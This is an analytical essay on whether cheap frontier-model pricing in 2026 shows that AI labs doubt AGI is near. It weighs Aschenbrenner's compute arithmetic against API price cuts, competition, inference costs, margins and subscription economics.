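# Why AI labs sell frontier models cheaply instead of keeping them for internal use

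## The argument that a lab close to AGI would stop selling

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work a skilled person can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies trying to build it, and their leaders say it is near. These labs also sell access to their frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and in 2026 labs cut their prices. Some observers see this as inconsistent, arguing that a lab that expected AGI soon would charge more for its models or keep them for its own research.

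Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likened the release of the company's GPT-5 model to the first atomic bomb test, according to the writer Cal Newport's October 2025 post *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* In the summer of 2026, Altman rejected the idea of keeping OpenAI's best models from the public. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview quoted in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. At first sight, it seems odd to sell something comparable to an atomic bomb to anyone who wants it, and to do so in a year of price cuts.

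The argument depends on how a lab divides its chips between serving customers and doing research. Customers' software reaches a model through an interface called an API, and the lab bills for each token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. Producing tokens takes inference, which means running a trained model. Research compute means the chips a lab uses for experiments and training. Many chips can do either job, so a lab that uses an hour of chip time on inference for a customer gives up whatever it could have learned by using that hour for research.

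### Aschenbrenner's arithmetic

The idea that this cost could become enormous comes in large part from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A lab with such a model could run vast numbers of copies on the chips it already had for inference. Aschenbrenner thought these copies could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which would set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research.

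In a footnote he estimates how many copies there might be. He expects fleets of tens of millions of GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) by 2027, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, each costing about $1 an hour. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, sold for about $0.03 per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought roughly 33,000 tokens. He treats that as one GPU's hourly output, which gives about a trillion tokens an hour for the whole fleet. He assumes a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the fleet's output would equal that of roughly 200 million people working day and night, or 100 million if half the chips go to experiments.

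Aschenbrenner rounds generously. Thirty million GPUs would produce 990 billion tokens an hour, or 165 million human-equivalents, before setting any chips aside. He offers the calculation only to show plausibility, and an error of that size does not undermine it.

A more doubtful step is Aschenbrenner's assumption that a much stronger model will cost about as much per token as GPT-4 did. His first reason is that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 did at its launch. His second is based on the Chinchilla scaling laws, an empirical rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. Under that rule, a hundredfold increase in effective training compute makes each token about ten times as expensive to generate. But he attributes about half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, to better algorithms, which here means a factor of ten. If those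 improvements make inference cheaper by the same factor, which he concedes they often but not always do, the two effects cancel.

Dwarkesh Patel pressed Aschenbrenner on this point in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview released with the essay. Patel estimated that an hour of human-equivalent output cost about 10 cents at the time. He suggested that a model trained on a far larger cluster might cost a thousand times more to run, or about $100 an hour, which might leave too little compute for hundreds of millions of AI workers. Aschenbrenner replied that he did not expect costs per token to rise that much, and that a tenfold increase would still leave 10 million automated researchers. Even a thousandfold increase would leave 100,000, compared with the few hundred people Aschenbrenner counted at a leading lab in 2024.

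The same figures show why selling might come to look foolish. At $0.03 per thousand tokens, 6,000 tokens sell for 18 cents. If those tokens did an hour of an AI researcher's work, the lab would be charging customers 18 cents for labour that it pays some of the highest salaries in the industry to get.

That comparison holds less well as a lab adds more automated researchers. Research also needs chips for experiments, which Aschenbrenner considers the most important bottleneck on an intelligence explosion. He expects a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up progress by about ten times. Past some point, then, another million copies would add little, and a lab might do better to sell the inference. But he thinks automated researchers might find a way to use the whole inference fleet for training and experiments, which could give them ten times as much compute for that work. The chips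 that serve customers would then be valuable for research even after the lab had all the automated labour it could use.

Aschenbrenner comes closest to the sceptics' conclusion in a footnote to his chapter on protecting labs from spies. He predicts "overwhelming pressure" to turn inference clusters over to automated AI researchers during the intelligence explosion. He raises this as a security concern, because the model's weights would then be on inference clusters too, and he worries that labs will guard those clusters less well than the ones used for training.

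Neither footnote predicts that labs will raise prices or stop selling before AGI. The pressure to do so begins once models can do the research themselves. Until then, Aschenbrenner expects sales to boom. He thought a company such as Google or Microsoft could plausibly be earning AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by around 2026, from "powerful but pre-AGI systems". He extended OpenAI's reported growth, from $1 billion a year in August 2023 to $2 billion six months later, and asked whether a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers might pay $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would bring in about $140 billion a year. On his account, revenue on this scale persuades companies to build larger clusters, and selling helps pay for the chips that automated researchers will later run on. A lab that followed the essay would therefore have had good reason to sell aggressively in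 2026.

In the interview, Aschenbrenner went a little further. Patel described a period in which a lab would use AGI only to make more AI researchers. Aschenbrenner thought the change would be more gradual but agreed about the priority, saying that the "highest ROI use" (return on investment) of such systems was to improve AI and solve robotics. But when they discussed a government-run AGI project, he said he still expected AIs to be "broadly deployed", perhaps with limits on the most dangerous capabilities.

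Patel made the case for withholding. He said the owners of a superintelligence with its own robot factories would need nothing from anyone else, and asked, "Why are they selling it to us?" Aschenbrenner said he did not know how economic distribution would work in such a world. But they were discussing the period after superintelligence, which is a much later stage than that of a lab that expects AGI in the next few years.

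### The sceptics' inference

The sceptics bring the point forward to the present and run it in reverse, from what labs do to what their leaders believe. In premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that AGI is near, as the leaders of the labs say.
2. A lab's chips and best models are then worth more in its own research than in sales.
3. A lab whose leaders believed this would act on it, by raising prices or by keeping its models.
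4. In fact the labs sell strong models cheaply to almost everyone.
5. So their leaders do not believe that AGI is near.

Newport's version concerns Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video. He wrote that a company that still expected its technology to run large parts of the economy soon "wouldn't be seeking to make a quick buck" from advertising alongside fake videos of historical figures. National Review's blog, The Corner, presented Newport as wondering whether such products were "an inadvertent confession" that the promised breakthroughs were not arriving. His argument needs some adjustment before it applies to API prices, because an app can look like a distraction from AGI whatever its price, while the argument from prices depends on premise 2, that the lab is giving up something more valuable.

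Matheus Popst's *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* lists such claims in order to rebut them. One is "If the Superintelligence were near, Anthropic wouldn't be cheap", where "cheap" means stingy. The claim goes on to say that Anthropic would let customers use its Claude Max subscription inside OpenCode, a coding tool from another developer. Between them, sceptics have taken both generosity and stinginess as signs that a lab doesn't believe superintelligence is near.

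Popst himself challenges premise 3. A lab needs investors, and he thinks they will pay for a share of online shopping revenue but not for a plan to build a superintelligence, have it invent a hundred drugs and live off the patents. Leaders who sincerely expected superintelligence would therefore still have to show ordinary sales. This seems right, but it explains why a lab would want revenue more than why it would want low prices, since a lab short of chips might raise more money by charging more.

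Premise 3 also combines two predictions, higher prices and withheld models, though either could be true without the other. The prediction of higher prices assumes that the lab keeps selling, but only to customers who pay more for an hour of chip time than the hour is worth to its own researchers. Withholding means that the lab finishes a model and does not put it on general sale at any price. A lab could withhold a model and still sell an older one very cheaply, so an observer who watched only prices would wrongly conclude that it was withholding nothing.

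### When low prices count as evidence

How much anyone can learn about belief from prices depends on a comparison. Low prices are evidence of disbelief only if a lab that did believe AGI was near would be less likely to set them. In terms of probability, an observer should take the odds that a lab disbelieves and multiply them by this ratio:

P(low prices | the lab disbelieves) ÷ P(low prices | the lab believes)

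Suppose the observer starts at even odds and thinks that a lab that doesn't believe in AGI would price low nine times in ten. If a believing lab would do so three times in ten, the likelihood ratio is 3, and seeing low prices should make the observer 75% confident that the lab doesn't believe. If a believing lab would do so eight times in ten, confidence should rise only to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but hardly anyone doubts that a disbelieving lab might sell cheaply. The disagreement is about how a believing lab would behave, which is uncertain, and the sceptics tend to assume an answer.

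Competition is one reason a lab close to AGI might behave in much the same way. The blogger Philipp Dubach doubts that scaling alone will lead to AGI, but argues that even if it arrived by 2028, several companies would probably reach it at about the same time. Competition between them would then push prices down towards the cost of running their AGIs, and most of the gains would go to users. If he is right, a lab couldn't charge much for AGI even if its leaders were certain it was coming. The lab could still stop selling, so Dubach's argument only weakens the prediction that it would raise prices.

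*Unit economics vs the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that labs may also end up competing on price instead of capability if progress slows, because customers can switch easily and because one model can be trained on another's outputs (distillation). Low prices therefore fit both a world with several near-AGIs and a world where progress has stalled, so prices alone can't show which one we are in. Consumer products are similarly ambiguous evidence. *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas*, an online thread, includes the explanation that such products encourage the building of computing capacity that AI researchers will need later. It also includes the explanation that progress had slowed and OpenAI wanted to capture the market for what current models could do.

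The complaints that labs sell too freely and that they restrict sales too much fail the comparison more clearly, because both can't be evidence that a lab doubts it is close to AGI. If a lab that believes it is close is less likely to sell without restriction, it must be more likely to restrict sales. A sceptic may cite either behaviour as a sign of disbelief, but a sceptic who cites both will reach the same conclusion whatever the lab does.

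Token prices also don't measure the chip time a lab gives up by selling. In Aschenbrenner's calculation, one GPU-hour yields 33,000 tokens and brings in $1. If better software let the same chip produce 330,000 tokens an hour, the lab could cut its price by 90% and still earn $1. The price cut alone would take no chip time away from research. But the same hour could now run ten times as many automated researchers, so the lab could be giving up more research by selling it, even as the token price fell. The share of chips that serves customers would therefore be more useful to the sceptics than token prices, but price lists don't show it.

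Withholding a model would be more striking than raising its price, but a lab could do either without believing that AGI is near. The newsletter Big Technology argues that a lab far ahead of its rivals should sell its models at a high markup, and that labs level with one another should sell products built on their models. It suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a narrow lead in mid-2026, might do best to keep their strongest models and use them to build software that competitors with older models could not match. The newsletter concedes that this would probably destroy their API revenue, a serious problem for companies preparing to go public. A lab could adopt this plan while expecting AGI to be decades away, so an observer would need to know why a lab withheld a model before treating the decision as a sign that it believes AGI is near.

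## The API price cuts of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut their API prices several times, and for some models by more than half. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Max Woolf, 2026) gives a timeline of the changes up to the end of September. The table lists the main changes, in dollars per million tokens, and adds the November models. Luna is OpenAI's small model, and Sol was its flagship until the larger Astra arrived in September. Anthropic's Fable is a higher-tier model than its Opus. A cache read reuses text that the model has already processed, and the labs charge much less for it than for new input.

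| Model | Price from | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | June 26 | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | July 30 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion | August 21 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
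| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| Fable 5 | June 9 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 |

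These figures match Anthropic's *Pricing* page, its product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the price lists that OpenAI published in September and November. The June prices match OpenAI's launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. GPT-6.2 Sol, also new in November, costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol.

The price of Anthropic's small model fell the most. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much as Haiku 4.5 did for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and half as much as Haiku 4.5 did for longer ones.

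### What stayed expensive

"Cheap" describes the lower end of this list better than the top. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best Opus model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) called it the company's most expensive release yet, but that is true only of the models Anthropic was selling widely at the time. The older Opus 4.1 had cost $15 for input and $75 for output, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the new price at less than half that of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. Newer Claude models also split the same text into about 30% more tokens. Adjusted for that difference, Fable 5 cost roughly $13 for input and $65 for output, still less than Opus 4.1.

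The price of the best model had fallen over the longer run, but it was still several times that of an ordinary one. In November, Astra cost four times as much as Sol.

Both labs also charge double for their fast modes. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-6.2 costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that, when Astra's output in this mode will cost $240 per million tokens. A lab short of chips can evidently charge a high price for some of its capacity while selling the rest cheaply.

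### What an agent session costs

Agents are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. At each step the software sends the model the history of the task so far, so most of the tokens are cache reads, which the model has already processed. Suppose a session uses 100 million cache-read tokens, 2 million new input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens. On GPT-5.6 Sol at its June price, the cache reads cost $50, the new input $10 and the output $15, or $75 in total. The same session costs $19 on GPT-6.1 Sol.

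It costs $145 on Fable 5, including $100 for cache reads. It costs $70 on Fable 5.1, where only the cache price changed, and $56 on Fable 5.2. Customers who looked only at the input and output prices in September would have thought Fable had not become cheaper.

Cache reads make up 98% of the tokens in this session but only about 69% of the Fable 5 bill, because an output token costs 50 times as much as a cache read. Cutting the cache price by 75% therefore reduces the bill by 52%. Woolf puts the saving at 70–75%, because he says cache reads are 96–99% of "total token expenditure". That is right if "expenditure" means money, but if it means tokens, and the mix of input and output stays as in this example, the saving is about 43% to 63%. The example leaves out the surcharge for storing new text in the cache, which at the cheapest rate would add at most $5 to each Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 bill.

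The example also assumes a fixed number of tokens, but newer models may use more or fewer. Opus 4.7 cost 30–40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at identical token prices, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) also includes the cost of failed attempts. A model that completes a task with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so at a one-in-three success rate, a finished task costs three times as much as a single attempt. With Opus 5.5, token use and prices both fell. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* says the model uses fewer tokens per task than Opus 5 and costs about 40% less to run on typical work.

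### Competition

The timing of the cuts suggests competition. OpenAI cut Luna's price three weeks after introducing GPT-5.6, though such cuts often take months, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). On August 10, Anthropic cancelled a scheduled price rise for its mid-range model, Sonnet 5. On September 22, the two labs released cheaper models within hours of each other. A week later, OpenAI halved Sol's cache-read price to 5% of the input price, the same ratio Anthropic had just introduced on Opus 5.5. Astra launched at the same input and output prices as Fable, and in November the successors to both models cost $8 for input and $40 for output.

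Woolf points out that a programmer can try a rival's model by changing a setting in a coding tool, or one line in a request to a service such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes companies that responded to rising AI bills by limiting use and looking for cheaper models, including those from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot.

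Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Several hosts can then sell the same model, and none can charge much more than it costs to serve. DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. In late May it cut the price of its stronger V4-Pro by 75%, according to *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* lists V4-Pro at about $0.44 and $0.87, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at $3 and $15.

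Luna's June price was more than twice V4-Pro's for input and about seven times as high for output. OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, which Woolf reproduces, suggests that Luna would have offered worse value than V4-Pro without the July cut. OpenAI also cut the price of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20% that day, which put it further below Kimi K3's.

Google can pay for AI with profits from its other businesses. MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers* argues that competitors with large profits elsewhere can keep their prices low and force OpenAI and Anthropic to cut faster than they would like. Google had released two cheaper Gemini models shortly before Luna's price fell.

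This pressure explains only part of the price cuts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Their revenue understates their effect on prices, since they charge little and other companies can host their open-weight models without paying them. But Fable 5.2's output still costs about 46 times as much as V4-Pro's, and customers buy it. Open-weight models seem to most constrain the prices of small American models, which fell by 80–90%. For the top models, whose input and output prices fell by closer to 20%, the main constraint is probably competition among the American labs.

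### Cheaper inference

Both labs say they cut prices because their models had become cheaper to run. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) attributes some of the savings to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available hardware so that fewer chips sit idle. Other savings came from rewriting kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a GPU. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of that rewriting, and OpenAI says the work cut the cost of serving the model by 20%.

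OpenAI also improved its speculative decoding. A language model normally produces one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the model. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, that pass yields several tokens. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, which raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

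Caching matters most for agents. As a model reads text, it computes intermediate results that it will need again when it writes. If the lab stores them, a later request that begins with exactly the same text can skip that computation. OpenAI's agent software therefore adds new material only at the end of the history, since a change near the beginning would make the stored results for everything after it unusable. The lab still has to store the results and move them in and out of memory, but that is far less work than reading the text again. DeepSeek's April price for cache reads on V4 Flash was 2% of its input price. Anthropic's was 10% for most models, which left room for the cut to 2.5% on Fable 5.1.

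These savings can't easily account for the 80% cut to Luna's price. If the 20% and 15% gains are separate and multiply, the cost per token falls by about 30%. OpenAI says that load balancing also made a dramatic difference but gives no figure. To earn the same revenue from each chip after an 80% cut, OpenAI would need to get five times as many tokens from it. The measured gains are also for Sol, not Luna. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the price cuts as a way of passing these gains on, but Sol's standard price did not change. Perhaps Luna did become that much cheaper to serve, but it seems more likely that the June price was well above cost and that OpenAI gave up part of its margin when DeepSeek undercut it.

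The labs' explanation is more convincing for Opus 5.5. Anthropic announced that the model takes less compute to serve than Opus 5, and it cut input and output prices by only 20%.

The efficiency gains OpenAI measured suggest that Sol, at least, became cheaper to run, although Tom's Hardware rejects efficiency as an explanation for the price cuts, saying that AI "is not suddenly cheaper to run". Lower costs made the cuts affordable, but competition better explains why so much of the saving reached customers. A company with no rivals wouldn't have to pass on the full saving. In the standard textbook case, with a straight-line demand curve, a monopolist passes on half of a fall in its costs.

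### Whether the prices cover the costs

The sceptics would have a stronger case if the labs were selling below cost, because each sale would then use up money as well as chips. The estimates most favourable to the labs come from Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who spoke to Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) in August 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He put the base cost of computing power at $10–15 million per megawatt of electrical power a data centre draws, and said Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. He also said that OpenAI had lost money on every use of GPT-4 on the chips of its day, and that the labs' margins had "really skyrocketed" over the previous year and a half.

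These are an outside analyst's estimates, and $50 million is a peak. SemiAnalysis sells its model of the labs' finances to subscribers and put the details of *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over 1B* (2026) behind a paywall, so most readers can't check its calculations.

Other estimates are lower but also put revenue above the cost of serving. The usual measure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of serving customers but not the cost of research and training. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates a gross margin of 48% for OpenAI from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship, based on $6.1 billion in total revenue and $3.2 billion in inference costs (figures also in the repost *Inside OpenAI's unit economics*, 2026). For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* uses press reports to estimate a 40% margin in 2025, and PitchBook's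 *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. All of these figures combine API sales with subscriptions.

Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, and the research firm Sacra reports its results up to September. Revenue was 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third, so the expense took about 48% of revenue and then 58%. Sacra warns that this is not a gross margin, because the expense includes more than serving customers. Still, revenue that covered all of Anthropic's computing must have covered the part that served customers. Quarterly results are usually unaudited, though, and some models could still sell below cost even if revenue exceeds expense overall.

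Anthropic attributed the third-quarter decline mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power. Opus 5.5 went on sale only eight days before the quarter ended, so the effect of the autumn price cuts will show up in later results.

The argument that AI labs subsidize their customers depends on counting training as a cost. SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that training is part of the cost of what the labs sell, and that margins that exclude it make the labs look more profitable than they are. Investors plainly paid for much of what customers used in 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic had about $1.8 billion left that year after paying for inference, but spent $4.1 billion on training. OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for the same year show $13.07 billion of revenue against $34 billion of costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

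SiliconANGLE is right that a lab has to keep paying to train new models if it wants to keep its customers. But selling less would increase the lab's losses, because once a model exists, any sale above the cost of serving it helps pay for the next one. The software engineer Sean Goedecke similarly says that inference must subsidise training. He also roughly estimates the cost of serving from the price of V4-Pro. Hosts that paid nothing to train that model compete to sell its output at about 87 cents per million tokens, which he takes to be close to the actual cost. GPT-6.1 Sol's output sells for more than eleven times as much. The comparison is loose because OpenAI does not publish Sol's size, but Sol would have to be far more expensive to run than V4-Pro before OpenAI lost money on it.

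### A price rise with close rivals

Suppose OpenAI's leaders became convinced that AGI was near and decided that the chips running GPT-6.1 Sol were worth four times as much to their own researchers as to customers. They might raise the price until the example session cost about $75 again, as the sceptics predict. But Opus 5.5 handles the same number of tokens for $38, so many customers would switch, leaving OpenAI with spare chips and less revenue.

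OpenAI might want the spare chips. In that case, raising the price would be a way of selling less, which OpenAI could also do by keeping the price at $19 and limiting each customer's usage. So for a lab with close rivals, predicting that it would charge more is hard to separate from predicting that it would sell less.

A lab with a clear lead has more freedom to charge high prices. Anthropic could charge double for Fable 5 in June, when it had little direct competition. OpenAI released a comparable model in September, and by November both companies had cut the price by a fifth. This could have happened without any change in their leaders' expectations about AGI. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who said that optimists about AI assume better models will be worth more and so cost more, but "that is not how normal technology makes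 it to market".

Some of the cuts may have gone further than competition required. GPT-6 Luna undercuts V4-Pro on both input and output, although V4 Flash's output is cheaper still. OpenAI could value its chips highly and still undercut V4-Pro rather than match it, because a small model needs much less chip time per token than a large one, so OpenAI could sell a lot of Luna without giving up much research.

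## Flat-rate subscriptions, market share and user data

API customers pay for every token. Subscribers instead pay a fixed monthly fee, from about $5 to $200 on the best-known plans, to use the lab's models up to some limit. Until they reach that limit, extra tokens cost them nothing, so they have no reason to use fewer, even when those tokens are expensive for the lab.

On a flat-rate plan, light users subsidize heavy ones. Suppose ten people each pay $20 a month. Nine of them cost the lab $5 a month each to serve, and the tenth costs $100, so the lab takes in $200 and spends $145. If one of the nine starts using the plan as heavily as the tenth, the lab spends $240 and loses $40.

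Coding agents turn light users into heavy ones. A person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while an agent can make thousands of requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that people on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who don't code spend less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about 20 times as much, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese article on the same filing.

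### What a heavy subscriber costs

Cursor, which sells a coding tool that competes with Claude Code, estimated that a $200 Claude subscription could use up to $2,000 of computing a month in 2025. A second source later put the figure at $5,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*. The blogger Martin Alderson thinks the $5,000 is the API price of the tokens, which is much higher than the cost of producing them. Like Goedecke, Alderson estimates that cost from what hosts charge for open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

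The agent session in the previous section makes the difference concrete. A subscriber who runs 70 such sessions in a month uses these tokens:

| Tokens in a month | At Opus 4.6's API prices | At hosts' prices for Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion cache reads | $3,500 | $490 |
| 140 million new input | $700 | $63 |
| 35 million output | $875 | $79 |
| Total | $5,075 | $632 |

After the $200 fee, the "subsidy" is $4,875 by the first measure and $432 by the second. The second depends on Alderson's guess that Opus is about as large as Kimi K2.5, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that it is not far off. Serving tokens to customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That is about 15% of revenue, and 15% of $5,075 is about $760. (The $2.4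 billion leaves out free users, whose computing Anthropic counts as marketing.)

Some subscribers could cost much more. Alderson prices one user's reported 150–200 million tokens a day at $400–600 and takes this to match the $5,000 a month, but over thirty days it would come to $12,000–18,000. The average Claude Code developer uses only about $6 of tokens a day at API prices, or $180 a month, which Alderson thinks costs Anthropic about $18 to serve.

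API prices are also an odd measure of how much a lab subsidizes subscribers, because they change when the lab changes its price list. The tokens in the table would cost $2,660 at Opus 5.5's prices. By that measure, the subsidy nearly halved in September, although Anthropic did not charge subscribers more.

Still, when chips are scarce, serving cost can understate what a subscriber's usage costs the lab. Anthropic told investors that demand had exceeded its available computing power. If a subscriber's agent uses capacity that an API customer would have bought for $5,000, Anthropic loses that revenue. The sceptics' argument depends on how much the same chip time is worth to the lab's own researchers, which neither column of the table shows.

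### Limits, outside tools and metering

Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-per-month ChatGPT Pro plan because people used it much more than the company expected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions*). That July, Anthropic announced weekly limits on its Pro and Max plans, effective August 28 (Tom's Guide, 2025, *Anthropic is putting a limit on a Claude AI feature*). Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, but said that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan (quoted in Willison, 2025).

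In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans to run outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that can keep agents working around the clock. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", as quoted in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The Decoder reported that Anthropic announced in May that it would allow the tools again but charge their use at API prices against a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200. OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent, at about the same time.

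Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* treats these credits as part of Anthropic's new pricing. But according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), the company paused the change on June 15, the day it was due to start, and outside tools continued to draw on ordinary subscription limits. In October, Anthropic added API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans and still let outside tools use those limits. It may have retreated because of competition or because of new chips. In May, it had agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and said this would let it raise usage limits.

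The labs were stricter about charging companies for usage. Anthropic moved its Enterprise plan to $20 per user plus API prices for usage, and OpenAI moved Codex to token-based rates in April 2026 (Willison, 2026, *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*). Willison, by contrast, was getting $2,180 worth of tokens a month from two personal subscriptions that cost $200 together, and had assumed that large companies got similar discounts.

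Google made the clearest price cut of the summer. On June 8 it reduced Google AI Plus from $7.99 to $4.99 a month and doubled the storage to 400 GB, according to a post by a Google product manager quoted in PhoneArena's *Google AI Plus drops to $4.99* (2026). Google's launch announcement confirms the earlier price. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the plan allows only twice as much use of the Gemini app as the free tier, so the cut probably cost Google more in lost subscription revenue than in extra chip time. Google had also lowered its top plan from $250 to $200 in May. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) links the new price competition to slower subscriber growth and more careful spending by companies.

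OpenAI and Anthropic competed through usage limits instead. OpenAI reset its users' limits almost every time it gained another million users, and let them save the resets for later, according to *大模型的价格战，打到硅谷了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Anthropic repeatedly extended subscribers' access to Fable 5, even though it was short of chips. The Decoder reported that on July 20 Anthropic ended a period of bonus usage, which reduced limits by a third, and let Max and Team Premium subscribers use only half of the reduced limit on Fable. Pro subscribers got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay API prices for Fable. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable from subscriptions altogether.

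Lowering a subscription's usage limit raises the effective price for anyone who reaches it. If a $200 plan allows a third fewer tokens, that user pays 50% more per token. Most of what the two labs did that summer did not show up in monthly fees. API price cuts can also lower the effective price of a subscription. Woolf notes that the 2026 cuts applied to use within Codex and Claude Code subscriptions, so the same fee bought more work.

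### Whether market share is worth buying

The usual reply to the sceptics is that labs sell cheaply to win customers before their habits settle. Anthropic's prospectus supports this. The company tells investors that free access is largely a way to build awareness and habits, and that developers who start using Claude on their own often persuade their employers to adopt it. Subscriptions, including business plans, brought in $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $13.1 billion from customers who pay by usage. A cheap personal plan can therefore be worth offering even if it earns little itself.

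A company that has built a model into its work finds it harder to switch, because it must also move its prompts, security rules and internal procedures. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says that Anthropic needs to win companies quickly and then make it hard for them to switch. Willison (2025) saw a weaker form of lock-in in the $200 plans, since most developers could justify paying for only one. By May 2026, though, he was paying for a $100 plan from each lab.

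Woolf objects that trying another model is trivial and that the labs have "little moat". Companies do seem to avoid committing to one model. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm a16z, 37% said their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Anthropic's contracts often let customers reduce their use or leave at short notice. The company has responded by offering discounted tokens to customers that commit to several years of minimum spending, which suggests that it doesn't expect habit alone to keep them.

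According to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This suggests that a lab can't rely for long on customers it won with an old model. It doesn't show that customers are disloyal, because many may have moved from one Claude model to the next.

Spending money to win loyal customers looks even less sensible for a lab that expects AGI within a few years. A customer who takes ten years to repay the cost of acquiring them is a poor investment if the economy will be unrecognisable in three. Better agents would also make switching easier, since they could rewrite prompts and migrate internal software. And if AGI is worth as much as the labs' leaders say, a larger share of today's chatbot market is worth little by comparison. I think the sceptics are right about lasting market share, but their argument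 is much weaker if customers repay that cost quickly.

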